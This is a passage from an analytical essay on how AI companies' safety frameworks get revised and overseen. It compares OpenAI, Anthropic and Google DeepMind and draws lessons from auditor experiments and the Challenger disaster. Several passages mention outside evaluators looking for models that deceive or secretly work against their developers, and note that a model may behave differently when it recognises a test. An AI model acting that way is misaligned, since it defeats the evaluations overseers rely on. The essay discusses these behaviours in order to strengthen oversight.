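The requirement not to raise the overall risk should prevent that, but it may fail when several companies apply it separately. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 2% chance of severe harm, and each company that then loosens its safeguards adds 0.2 percentage points. Each could reasonably call its own contribution too small to matter, but if five companies loosened their safeguards, the risk would rise to 3%. To anticipate this, a company would have to consider how the others were likely to respond, which the clause does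 not require OpenAI to do.

OpenAI may be able to take a rival's behaviour into account without using the clause. When its safety advisers assess whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient, they consider, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. A careless rival could therefore lead them to accept weaker safeguards without a formal adjustment. OpenAI would then not have to acknowledge the change publicly or show that it was still more protective than the rival.

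## Who should hold the power to revise, and does outside approval help?

OpenAI's clause on rivals lets the company decide whether it may weaken its own safeguards. The people who want the change can also judge the evidence for it and approve it. A rule can instead give these powers to different people.

### Four powers

For the AI agent's approval rule, an engineer might *propose* that minor changes no longer need a human's consent. Someone has to *certify* that reviewers went through 10,000 requests without rejecting one. The safety committee then *approves* the proposal or turns it down, and the board may be able to *veto* an approval within two weeks.

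Approval and veto powers differ mainly in what happens when the people who hold them are too busy to act. If a change needs a board's approval and the board doesn't meet, the old rule stays, whereas if the board only has a veto, the change goes through. A part-time outsider therefore protects a rule better with approval power than with a veto, though sensible changes will also have to wait for the outsider's approval.

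Certification can decide whether a rule applies. OpenAI's commitment to halt work on a Critical model arguably had no effect until OpenAI itself declared that Astra was Critical. Whoever certifies can keep a strict rule from ever taking effect without proposing any change to its text.

### What each candidate knows and wants

| Candidate | What they know | What they stand to gain | Power that suits them |
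|---|---|---|---|
| The rule's author | Why each clause is there | Often an easier rule, and credit for having written a good one | Propose |
| A safety officer | Test results, and how staff get round the rule | A safer company, but the chief executive controls their career | Propose, and tighten in an emergency |
| The board | The company's finances and plans, mostly as managers present them | A successful company | Approve |
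| An independent trust | Whatever the company tells it | Reputation, if its members own no shares | Approve loosening |
| An outside auditor | Testing methods, and sometimes how rivals work | The next contract | Certify |
| A regulator | The whole industry, but less about each model | Avoiding blame | Veto |
| Several of these jointly | More than any one of them | Depends on who they are | Approve the most dangerous changes |

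A regulator may be too strict as well as too lenient. The public can see the victims of a harmful product and blame the official who approved it, but few people learn that they would have benefited from a useful product that was refused. With joint approval, there is also a risk that each signatory assumes another has read the evidence.

A second approver helps only if they make different mistakes from the first. Suppose a company considers 100 proposals to loosen rules, 50 good and 50 bad. Its board approves 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, so 45 good changes and 15 bad ones get through. If an outsider with the same record must also agree, and judges independently, about 40 good changes and 4 or 5 bad ones get through. But if the outsider sees only a summary written by the company's managers, the two will tend to make the same mistakes, and the outsider's approval will help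 very little.

### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has reached a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It also reviews proposed changes to the framework. The chief executive, or a designee, can accept or reject the group's recommendations. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. The framework also lets leaders decide without the group, so that it cannot "filibuster".

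The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business and gave undertakings to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company, and the committee is part of the Foundation's board. It can order extra protections or stop a release, even one that OpenAI's own thresholds would allow. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.

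The body that could block a loosening of the rules is only partly outside OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, points out that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The undertakings required one more director who does not sit on both boards, and OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. The critics also doubt that the committee has enough staff for its work.

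The attorneys general don't approve changes to the framework. They can hold OpenAI to its undertakings, and the company has a reason to document its decisions because they may question it. But OpenAI could keep every undertaking and still revise the framework unwisely.

### Anthropic

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the safety officer propose changes to the safety policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the same two people decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy. The people who propose changes to the policy therefore also have most of the power to certify compliance with it.

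The trust is a small group of people with no shares in Anthropic. The company designed it to choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trustees can't refuse a bad revision themselves, but they can appoint directors who would, so their power over the policy is mostly indirect. Their independence is also limited. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

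In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the trust more control over who examines Anthropic's risk reports. The trust can now ask for an outside review of any report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the reviewers it chooses. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The staff who do the review and their managers must have no shares in Anthropic or close personal ties to people there. Anthropic also doesn't want reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.

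Anthropic may withhold parts of a report from these reviewers only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the material is sensitive. It asks them to publish their comments within 30 days and to say in them whether the public version omits anything important to their disagreements. They may also criticise how Anthropic treated them. But their comments don't bind the company and may arrive after it has made its decision.

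The trust has a veto in one situation. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models already create similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. A veto is sensible here, because a company that wants to continue will find it easy to believe that its rivals are worse. But the veto covers decisions about a model, not changes to the policy, so the chief executive and the board could remove it from the next version after only consulting the trust.

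Another clause shows how to stop one person from controlling certification. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each judge a report to be "significantly redacted", which makes an outside review compulsory for the most capable models. A company could use the same method for revision triggers, letting any one of several people declare that a trigger for tightening the rules has been met.

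### Google DeepMind and the comparison

Google DeepMind has no equivalent of the trust or the Foundation. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 made internal bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council, responsible for approving the response to a dangerous capability. DeepMind's founders had negotiated with Google for a more independent legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

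| Company | Who judges whether a threshold has been reached | Who decides on a change to the policy | Can an outsider block a loosening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, subject to leadership | The chief executive or a deputy, subject to the board | Only the Foundation's board and its committee, which overlap heavily with the company |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the safety officer | The board, after consulting the trust | No, the trust can only comment |
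| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | Internal bodies | No |

All three companies have signed the European Union's Code of Practice, which requires them to send the EU's AI Office each updated framework within five business days of confirming it. The office can object, but by then the change is already in force. The AI Act also allows the European Commission to restrict a dangerous model in the European market or withdraw it. A company that loosened its policy too far might therefore lose customers in Europe, though the Commission would be acting against the model and not the revision.

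### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. The first agreements followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that will work inside the company. None of them can stop a release or a change of policy. At most, they could become the company's certifiers, and under the terms of the agreements they are far from that role.

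Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation by its models. Transluce accepts no payment and will see the raw reasoning of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. It can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report, and Transluce may not publish results about unreleased models. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, which can also hear disputes.

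That last term could matter more than the public report. It gives the committee, the only body with power to stop a release, evidence that OpenAI's managers didn't write. But the public may not learn about a problem in a model before its release, even if the committee does.

Apollo Research sent six people to OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of the agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its own limits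 essential to the agreement.

Critics thought the access fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

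By 4 December, Apollo was complaining publicly. Its head of research said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. Apollo's right to describe the assessment's limits still worked, since outsiders know how narrow the assessment is before they read its conclusions.

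Outside organisations can have some effect by commenting, even without a veto. METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research on 5 November, and NPR reports that it led to calls for new regulation. Five days later, Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met. METR may have had little to do with the timing, since Anthropic relied on its own forecasts. But an outside organisation had quantified the acceleration, which would have made it harder for Anthropic to defend a long silence.

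### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on outside certification comes from Indian factories, where Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested whether auditors become more honest when they no longer depend on the companies they check (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

The state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported illegal pollution risked losing the customer. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half the plants, picked at random, had to follow new rules:

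- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, not from the plant.
- Other technicians revisited some plants without warning and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those repeat measurements.

The other plants kept the old system. Technicians measured their pollution too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual chimney emissions.

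Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine particles of soot and dust), but 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a standard.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules changed who chose and paid them, so the improvement can't have come simply from using more honest auditors.

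The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would make a plant in the middle of the range cleaner than about 58% of the others. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to face penalties once the regulator had accurate reports. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and honest audits might have changed much less without that threat.

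The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. An AI company that copied only the central payment might get a much smaller effect. The repeat measurements may have been essential, because without them an auditor with a guaranteed fee could save effort by inventing the numbers.

### From chimneys to AI models

The Gujarat trial supports outside certification much more than outside approval. The auditors measured whether a plant met a fixed limit. Nobody asked them whether the limit should change, a question that also depends on how much pollution people will accept in return for what the plant makes. Similarly, an AI evaluator may be very good at finding out what a model can do but have no special authority on how much risk the public should bear.

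AI evaluators now work in conditions closer to Gujarat's old system. OpenAI chose its four assessors and sets the limits of their access. Transluce refused payment, which removes one source of pressure, but it hopes to do a broader assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI can decide not to go ahead. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. None of this shows that any assessor has been dishonest. But Gujarat's auditors could also have reported honestly, and they still passed most of the polluting plants.

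AI companies could instead pay into a common fund, and an independent body could use the money to hire evaluators and assign them to companies. With only a handful of qualified groups, random assignment would still often pair a company with an evaluator it knows well, but the company could no longer punish a critical evaluator by hiring another. A second group could repeat a sample of the tests. Checking AI tests this way is harder than checking smoke measurements, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and two careful, honest teams can disagree.

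Random choice is less useful for deciding what to examine. In an experiment that ran alongside the audit trial, Duflo and colleagues doubled the number of inspections at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that compliance barely rose. They estimated that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, because its officials had a good idea of which plants were worst.

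It would be better to assign evaluators at random and let them decide where to look. OpenAI has partly done this with METR, which can set its own priorities within one large training run, although the two agreed in advance which run it would be. Apollo's complaint about scope is serious because even an honest evaluator can produce a misleading report if the developer limits what it can examine.

### Objections to outside approval

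The most obvious objection to outside approval is delay. Anthropic gives its reviewers 30 days, and at the current pace, the length of task that AI models can complete grows by about a fifth in that time. If a rule is blocking urgent work, such as fixing a security flaw, a month is far too long. A waiver that expires within a day or two can deal with the emergency while the rule stays in place. For ordinary changes, a company can name a substitute approver in case the usual one doesn't answer. It shouldn't treat silence as consent, because it could then loosen a rule by submitting the change when reviewers are on holiday.

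Expertise is scarce too. Anthropic says in its policy that the public reviews it wants are an experiment, with no well-established organisations or procedures for carrying them out. The people best able to judge a frontier model have often worked for an AI company or want to. AVERI, a non-profit that the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, promotes outside audits and develops standards for them. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), it has defined four levels of assurance so that readers can tell a deep audit from a shallow one. Until there are more auditors, a company could ask outsiders to approve only its few most important rules.

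An approver may also come to share the company's view through regular meetings, friendships or the hope of a job there, even without a bribe. Fixed terms and a ban on later employment with the company help, though they make it even harder to find qualified people. A panel that meets only employees who favor a change will hear one side, so safety staff who oppose the change should be able to speak to the panel in private.

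Secrecy also makes outside approval difficult, because someone judging whether a safeguard is strong enough may need to know exactly how to defeat it. The problem isn't hopeless, since data monitoring committees in clinical trials see confidential results and usually keep them secret. Technology can also reduce what each side has to reveal. MINT Research describes a test arrangement in which, as researchers at Google DeepMind put it, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This doesn't help with other checks, such as whether staff are following the security rules.

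Companies sometimes have good reason to see findings before they are published. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's published principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems first. This is normal practice for software flaws, because criminals could exploit a flaw that is made public before it is fixed. But a company could also use the time to loosen a rule that the findings show it has broken. A ban on loosening the rule until the report is published would prevent this.

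### Approval only for loosening

The most worrying objection to outside approval is that someone who can block a bad change can also block a good one. If a company needs a trust's consent for every revision, it may not be able to tighten a rule as soon as it discovers a danger. The usual reply is that only loosening a rule should need outside approval.

In the earlier example, adding the outsider prevented 10.5 bad changes on average and lost 4.5 good ones. This was worthwhile if losing a good change did less than about 2.3 times as much harm as letting a bad one through. That is usually true when loosening a rule, because a wrong approval may cause an accident and a wrong refusal mostly wastes time. The harms are reversed when tightening a rule, so the same approver with the same judgment can improve decisions about loosening and make decisions about tightening worse.

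Many revisions loosen a rule in some ways and tighten it in others, so the company needs a test for which procedure applies. It could count a change as a loosening if, in any situation, the new text permits something the old text forbade. Under this test, Anthropic's new threshold for biological weapons in May 2026 would have needed approval, because it was looser for some models, though stricter for others. The company could split such a revision in two, put the stricter part into force immediately and send the rest to the approver. If staff disagree about whether a change loosens the rule, the safety officer or any director should be able to send it for approval.

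Over time, however, rules that are easy to tighten and hard to loosen tend to become stricter than anyone intended. People who know this may hesitate to tighten a rule because they can't be sure of getting the old one back. Making the change temporary avoids this problem. The safety officer could add a second approver for the agent's requests for ninety days, after which the old rule would return unless the committee voted to keep the new one. Returning to the old rule would not need the outsider's approval again, because the outsider had already accepted it.

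### A government veto

A trust or an auditor can constrain only a company that has agreed to have one. In November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation that would apply to every frontier developer. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the proposal's five principles, which begin with compulsory risk assessments and outside testing. Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside the companies, and the government could block dangerous training. Companies could still rewrite their own policies, but weakening a policy would no longer let them go ahead with training that the government had blocked.

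A law would also weaken Anthropic's argument for dropping its commitment to pause, because its rivals would face the same limits. That is a considerable advantage over any arrangement inside one company. But the law would not bind developers in other countries, so governments would still face pressure to loosen it if foreign companies moved ahead.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term usually means that a regulator serves the companies it oversees. Here the charge is that a leading company wants rules that it can afford and smaller rivals can't. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

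Sacks had made a more specific version of the argument in October about a bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as frontier systems, and that Sacks warned this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. California's threshold is ten times higher. Sacks has a point about fixed thresholds. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $10 million today will cost $2.5 million in four years, and the law will reach smaller and smaller companies without anyone voting to extend it. That is a reason to review the threshold regularly, as California has to, but it doesn't justify having no outside check.

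*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes a preference for product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker, over an approval regime. Under liability, no official has to understand a model before its release, and careful companies face little cost. Liability works less well for the harms that safety frameworks are meant to prevent. A company can't pay for a pandemic, and if it would go bankrupt after paying for a small fraction of the damage, the rest doesn't affect its decisions.

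Amodei also has critics who want more regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself when Amodei's own company is winning the race. Karpf and Sacks disagree about almost everything else, but both object to letting a company write the rules for itself and its rivals. Anthropic's knowledge of the technology makes it a useful source of proposals but doesn't qualify it to approve the final text.

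The strength of a government veto depends heavily on who has to prove what. Under the bill Anthropic circulated in October, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). If tests neither established the danger nor ruled it out, as happened with Anthropic's biology tests in 2025, the government could not block the model. If the company instead had to show that its model was safe, the same results would hold the model back.

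## Does a public record of changes prevent quiet erosion?

An outside approver can block a loosening only if someone asks for approval. Rules often weaken without anyone asking, and a revision log may bring this into the open. How well it works depends on how the rule weakens. The AI agent's approval rule, which covers every change to production systems, could erode by four routes:

- *Silent edit:* the company rewrites "every change" as "every major change" and tells nobody.
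- *Incomplete summary:* the company announces a new version and lists what is new, but leaves out that minor changes no longer need approval.
- *Reinterpretation:* the text stays the same, but managers decide that one approval can cover a whole night's changes.
- *Accumulating waivers:* the company makes an exception for one urgent repair, then for another, until exceptions are routine.

A complete log of edits would expose a silent edit or an incomplete summary, but not a reinterpretation or a waiver.

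### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018, Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project to help weapons systems identify targets. Google left the project and published AI principles with a list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the principles and dropped the list, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

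Google announced the new principles but not the end of the pledge. The announcement, *Responsible AI*, sets out three broad tenets and explains that AI has spread widely and that countries are competing to lead in it. It does not mention weapons or the old list. Gizmodo reported that Google had also added a note to its 2018 post saying that it had updated the principles and where to find them.

Within a day, journalists compared the new page with old copies and found that the pledge was gone. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) relied on screenshots, and a report summarised by OODA Loop used a copy saved by the Internet Archive. A Google spokesperson declined to answer specific questions and pointed to a company blog post.

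Google's old principles ruled out whole kinds of use, while under the new ones Google weighs the benefits and risks of each project. Google still says its work will be consistent with international law and human rights. It also argues that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that supports national security. That is a serious argument against a blanket ban on weapons work, but Google offered it as a reason for the new principles without saying which promise it was dropping.

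### What OpenAI's change log left out

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 with a log of twelve changes. The log did not mention that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of *fine-tuned* models, which have had extra training on a particular kind of task. Someone who wanted to misuse a model could fine-tune it to bring out dangerous abilities. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed the omission. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments", but also reports that he was happy overall to see the update.

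The two texts support Adler. In a passage that ailabwatch quotes, OpenAI had promised to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". In version 2, OpenAI says only that it should adapt its tests to the access people will have, and gives fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights it will release. In the nearest log entry, OpenAI writes that the new version provides more detail on how it draws out a model's abilities, so a reader would not learn from the entry that OpenAI had narrowed a requirement.

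The log also omits a change to outside audits. OpenAI had promised that independent third parties would audit its test results. Under version 2, it will work with outside testers if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing and if such testing is available and feasible. The log also leaves out that OpenAI stopped tracking "unknown unknowns", a category for dangers nobody had yet identified. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, on the blog thezvi, tells readers not to rely on the log because it is incomplete.

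The framework contains a partial defence of the change. OpenAI describes the log as listing only "key changes", and it includes some that loosened the framework, such as removing persuasion and giving safety drills a lower priority. OpenAI still tests versions of its models that almost never refuse dangerous requests, which covers part of what a hostile fine-tuner would do. The framework can also require a new assessment if OpenAI lets customers fine-tune an existing model. In August 2025, before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned one for harmful uses to see how dangerous it could become. The narrower requirement may therefore have been sensible, but readers could judge it only after Adler found it.

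Even a complete log might have come too late. According to ailabwatch, a severe critic of OpenAI, the company had ignored its promises on fine-tuned models and outside audits while they were still in force. If so, a log entry in April 2025 would have recorded the end of rules that staff had already stopped following.

Anthropic's summaries also have gaps. Its list of notable changes in October 2024 left out the wider pause exception. On its web page, Anthropic describes version 2.1 of its policy as "minor updates" and mentions a new commitment to reconsider its thresholds, but not that the same version dropped its promise to write the next level's tests in advance. That change appears only in the changelog inside the policy.

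### Old words, new meaning

A requirement can also come to cover less while its wording stays the same. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. But the same table describes the danger in terms of models that can also act for long periods without human direction, so it is unclear whether the requirement covers every High model or only those with both abilities. ailabwatch pointed out the ambiguity in April 2025.

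The wording became important in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models with both abilities and that it had complied. Both readings fit the text, but OpenAI chose between them when the stricter one might have delayed a release.

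A company could reduce this problem by logging its interpretations as well as its edits. Each entry would give the unclear passage, the possible readings, the one the company chose and the date. Later managers could still change the interpretation, but they would have to explain why. OpenAI already records the decisions and reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group, and employees can request a summary, though the public can't. In 2024, after replacing some tests without updating its policy, Anthropic said it would clarify ambiguities proactively.

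### Waivers and the Challenger disaster

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, traced how NASA and Morton Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, had come to accept damage to these seals.

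Neither organisation had originally expected hot gas to touch the O-rings at all.

| Date | What they learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a main seal in flight for the first time | Kept flying, without entering the damage in NASA's problem-tracking system |
| December 1982 | The backup seal might not hold once the joint bent under pressure | Reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
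| February 1984 | Gas had eroded main seals in two joints | Kept flying, after calculating that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and that a seal would survive 0.095 |
| June 1985 | A main seal had eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup was damaged too | Placed a constraint on launches in July, then waived it for six flights in a row |

A launch constraint was a problem that managers had to resolve, or show to be harmless for the next flight, before the shuttle could fly. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster project manager, imposed the constraint and also had the authority to waive it. When one commissioner suggested that NASA had raised the amount of damage it would accept as the damage got worse, Mulloy agreed that this had happened with the seal that failed completely.

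NASA and Thiokol had written most of this down. In 1978, a NASA engineer warned in a memo that a poor seal could lead to catastrophic failure. In July 1985, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to his managers that the company could lose a flight and the people on it. At an August briefing, NASA headquarters received a list of every earlier case of O-ring damage and the conclusion that it was safe to keep flying.

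The information often didn't reach the people who needed it. The Commission found that the senior managers responsible for approving Challenger's flight didn't know about the launch constraint or the six waivers. The paperwork for the final readiness reviews was several inches thick but never mentioned the O-ring problem.

The tracking system also wrongly showed the problem as closed. In December 1985, Thiokol proposed closing it while its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked why, Thiokol manager Brian Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy and a colleague said they had rejected the proposal, but staff marked the problem as closed anyway, five days before the launch, so the constraint did not come up as an open problem in the review for Challenger's flight.

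Even accurate records are of little use if people compare the wrong entries. The night before Challenger's launch, managers considered whether cold weather made damage more likely, but they looked only at earlier flights with damage, which showed no clear pattern. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it counted damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer and on all 4 flights at 63°F or colder. Challenger's joint was at about 31°F. If temperature had made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest earlier flights were all among the seven with damage.

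### Mistake or misconduct?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the Commission's archive of more than 200,000 documents to reconstruct NASA's decisions about the boosters from 1977 onwards. She found that engineers and managers gradually came to accept what they would once have treated as a warning, which allowed them to "carry on as if nothing were wrong". She called this the *normalisation of deviance*.

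In her account, this happened because the damage came in small steps. Most flights had no seal damage. When a seal was damaged, engineers looked for a local cause, fixed it, and used tests and calculations to show that the risk was acceptable. They then judged the next case against that analysis rather than the original expectation of no damage. Vaughan concluded that the managers had followed NASA's rules, even when they appeared to break them, and that the disaster was a mistake rather than misconduct.

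Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, found most of this persuasive but thought Vaughan went too far in ruling out wrongdoing. People can follow every procedure and still know that what they are doing is dangerous. He accepted that there was no clear evidence of this at NASA, but noted that Vaughan had limited access to events at Thiokol. When NASA asked Thiokol about the cold, its engineers took the extremely unusual step of advising against launching, even though they lacked firm data. They may have been more worried beforehand than the records suggest, and Boisjoly's memo shows that at least one of them was.

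This disagreement affects how much a log can help. The Commission thought the launch would probably not have gone ahead if the people who approved it had known all the facts. On that view, a better record might have saved the crew. But if Vaughan is right, the people who knew most about the seals had the facts and still considered the seals safe enough, so giving those people a better record would have changed little. NASA would have needed a limit on damage that it set before any occurred, or a reviewer who had not grown used to the problem. If Meiksins's suspicion is right, worried engineers also needed a way to reach someone other than their own managers.

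NASA made a similar mistake after the Commission had published its findings. Foam had broken loose on many shuttle flights, and NASA had come to treat this as a maintenance problem. In 2003, a piece of foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke apart on its return, killing another seven astronauts. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* calls Vaughan's work prescient because of this accident.

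A log is more useful against repeated waivers if reaching a set number has a consequence. For example, a company could let a manager grant two waivers of its approval rule per quarter but require the board's consent for a third. If NASA had sent the third waiver of its launch constraint to senior managers, they would have heard about it before the flight of 3 October 1985, almost four months before Challenger's last launch.

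### What a useful log contains

The table lists what a log entry should contain, with an invented example for the agent rule. It also compares Anthropic's public records with OpenAI's log of April 2025.

| Item | Example for the agent rule | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new text | "Every change" becomes "every change except restarts" | Old versions online, some with marked-up copies | Descriptions only |
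| Direction | Loosening | Not labelled | Not labelled |
| Reason | Waiting for approval delayed repairs at night | Given for most changes | Given for some changes |
| Evidence | No harmful request among 4,000 restarts | Little | None in the log |
| Approver | The board | Not named in the web page's entries | Not named |
| Date | Approved 3 March, in force 3 April | Given for each version | Given for the version |
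| Waivers | Two since the last review, both expired | No list, though it disclosed four shortfalls in 2024 | No list |

Someone other than the people proposing a change should label whether it loosens or tightens the rules, so that the proposers can't pass off a loosening as a clarification. Changes that loosen the rules should also come first in the log, since readers can easily miss one important change among a dozen harmless ones.

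Each entry should compare the new text with the original rule as well as the previous version. Suppose a company starts by having reviewers read every request in full, then cuts the share they read by a tenth each quarter. Each cut looks small, but after two years they are reading only 43% of requests. NASA lost sight of its original expectation that the seals would not be damaged in the same gradual way.

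Anthropic's records are much easier to check than OpenAI's. Its page links to redlines, or marked-up copies, for four of the policy's first seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a redline would be nearly unreadable, but Anthropic could have published a list of every old commitment and whether it was kept, changed or dropped.

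Without an archive, a company could quietly remove safety goals it was about to miss. Anthropic keeps an archive of its former safety goals, so when one disappears from the current list, readers can find out whether the company met it or gave up. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that it had launched a set of ambitious research projects, and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for each.

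Outsiders can keep records too. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' web pages, stores a dated fingerprint of each version (a code that changes if even one character does) and compares the versions sentence by sentence. In July 2026, it recorded an edit to OpenAI's page about its Frontier Governance Framework. The edit was harmless: it removed a title line and added the word "Loading…". The comparison covered the eight sentences on the page, but the framework itself is in a separate, linked document. Anyone who wants to catch silent edits needs to track that document as well.

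Outsiders depend largely on employees to find out when staff have stopped following a rule. Anthropic's updated policy on reporting breaches, published in March 2026, gives staff more ways to report and lets them ask informally whether something might be a breach. OpenAI also lets any employee raise concerns about breaches of its framework and says it will track and investigate them.

### What the law requires

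California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has required part of this record since January 2026. A large developer that makes a material change to its published framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about whether the developer is following its framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the law covers.

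New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Its main requirements are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

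As of early December 2026, California does not seem to have announced any penalty over a framework change, and New York can't yet impose one. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, an early test of California's law, concerned whether OpenAI had followed its framework, not whether it had disclosed a change.

These duties work best against silent edits. A company would also take a legal risk if it omitted a major loosening from its justification, though the company itself first decides which changes are material. Reinterpreting or waiving a rule doesn't change the text, so neither creates a duty to publish anything. A waiver could still break the separate duty to comply with the framework, unless the framework allows waivers.

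A company can also choose which document the law applies to. If OpenAI loosened a practice that appears in its Preparedness Framework but not in the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote to meet legal requirements, it might not have to publish or justify the change. The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, which Axios reported in August 2026, will show how much OpenAI chooses to disclose, especially about what happens to the halt clause.

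### Loosening in plain sight

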